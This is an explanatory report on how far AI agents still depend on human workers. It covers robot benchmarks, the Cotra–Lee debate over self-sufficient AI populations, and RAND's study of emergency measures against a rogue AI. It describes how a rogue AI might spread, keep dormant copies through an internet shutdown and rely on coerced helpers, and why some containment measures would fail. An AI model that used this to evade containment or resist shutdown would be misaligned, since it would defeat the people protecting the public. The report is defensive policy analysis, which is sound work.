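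An agent that could operate robots would need fewer human helpers, and robots have improved quickly in 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into a robot's movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the robot's speed. If the 96% applied to each bracket and the robot handled one a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to correct those failures.

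General-purpose language models, which agents already run on, can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end of an episode, and the models together left only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

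GPT-6.2 Astra has also improved at operating real robots. The robotics company XDOF tested it on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, 30 times each. Its average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Harder tasks are still slow and expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports another test with real robots, in which the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. It took about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees per completed task. Those fees are more than four times the median offer of $25 on RentAHuman, so even an agent with a robot would often save money by hiring a person. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year,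 the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks, for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months of data is a weak basis for the faster forecast.

Keeping AI systems running without people would take much broader skills. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could make more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply and repair the buildings that housed its chips. To keep growing, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Chip making leaves little room for error, and an advanced chip takes far more than 100 steps to make. Even a 100-step process would succeed less than 2% of the time if each step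 had an independent 96% chance of success and nobody could correct mistakes.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when a self-sufficient AI population might exist. Cotra thinks it might happen within five years of early 2026, and more likely than not within ten. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10% and gives a median of 50 years.

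Lee argues mainly that robots need to be cheap, durable and easy to repair as well as capable. A robot would not be worth making if its elbow motor wore out after a week and it had to go back to the factory. The human hand also has far better touch and control than a robot's. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with people, because it is cheaper to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. Cotra replies that poor control holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do.

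The newest robot results support Cotra's view on control. The success rate on XDOF's 16 tasks doubled in two months with a new model, which suggests that the old model had limited the robots more than their hands did. But none of these tests measured how long a robot lasts, so they don't address Lee's point about durability.

They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Many workers know how to keep one particular machine working and have never written it down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because chips are scarce and making more is profitable. Cotra also thinks a sufficiently capable AI could relearn it from textbooks and by trial and error. The argument from profit is more convincing for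 chip factories than for their many ordinary suppliers, which have less money to gain from automation.

The number of robots is another difficulty for the ten-year forecast. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion of them, while Cotra puts current production of humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. To reach that total in ten years, output would have to multiply by about 2.6 each year. Cotra's forecast could still come true if an AI population needed far fewer robots or developed another technology, such as tiny self-replicating machines.

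An AI population could become dangerous well before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions of people to keep it going. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people might be enough. Lee doubts that so few could do it, because mines, forests and cable networks are spread around the world and each needs someone on site.

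Those tens of millions of people give defenders little control over a single rogue agent. Workers at power stations and chip factories, like an electricity company, can't cut off one agent without cutting off everyone else. An agent with one rented server needs only a few helpers of its own. Dependence on the wider workforce would matter if an AI became so dangerous that governments were prepared to cut off computing for everyone.

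### Emergency measures against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do quickly and on its own if a rogue AI were spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Such an AI might also be able to survive without human maintainers.

| Measure | What it would take | Cost to everyone else |
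|---|---|---|
| Damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | About 50–100 explosions to cover the contiguous US with strong pulses | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Withdraw the routes that networks use to find each other | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign | Loss of most internet service |
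| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the US | Most name lookups fail after about a day |
| Disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Severe disruption, and some regions possibly cut off |
| Release software that hunts the AI or uses up its processors | Programs that can spread and compete with the AI | Lost computing power, and a risk of losing control of the new programs too |

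The electromagnetic pulse is the least attractive option. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection, so nobody can be sure that the pulse would destroy the right machines. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear explosions, which other nuclear powers might mistake for the start of a war. The damage could also weaken people's ability to fight the AI more than it weakened the AI.

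An internet shutdown could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But shutting down the domain name system would hurt people more than the AI, which could connect using stored numeric addresses. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. As Vermeer notes, a shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to hunt for it without using the internet.

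During a shutdown, an autonomous economic actor could neither earn money nor pay its suppliers. But a copy stored on a disk costs almost nothing to keep and could start working again when service returned, so a short shutdown would help only if investigators already knew where to look for the copies.

Vermeer considers hunting software relatively more likely to work, though still speculative. A defender could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. Limits on how many processors a rogue AI can rent would increase this advantage. However, the software might need so much independence to beat the AI that its makers could not control it.

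Vermeer concludes that existing global measures are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. This conclusion applies only to drastic, worldwide measures, which would be far out of proportion against an agent with a few rented servers. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets.

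Governments would also need to know who was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping international responses. Hosting records and payment trails could help, because they might show whether an agent or a government was paying the agent's bills.

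Under a cheaper emergency plan, model companies, hosts and token issuers would agree in advance on how to suspend suspect accounts together. Private companies can act quickly enough, as Tether and Circle did after the Binance breach. But they also froze some bystanders' wallets, so the plan would need a quick way for innocent customers to get their accounts back.
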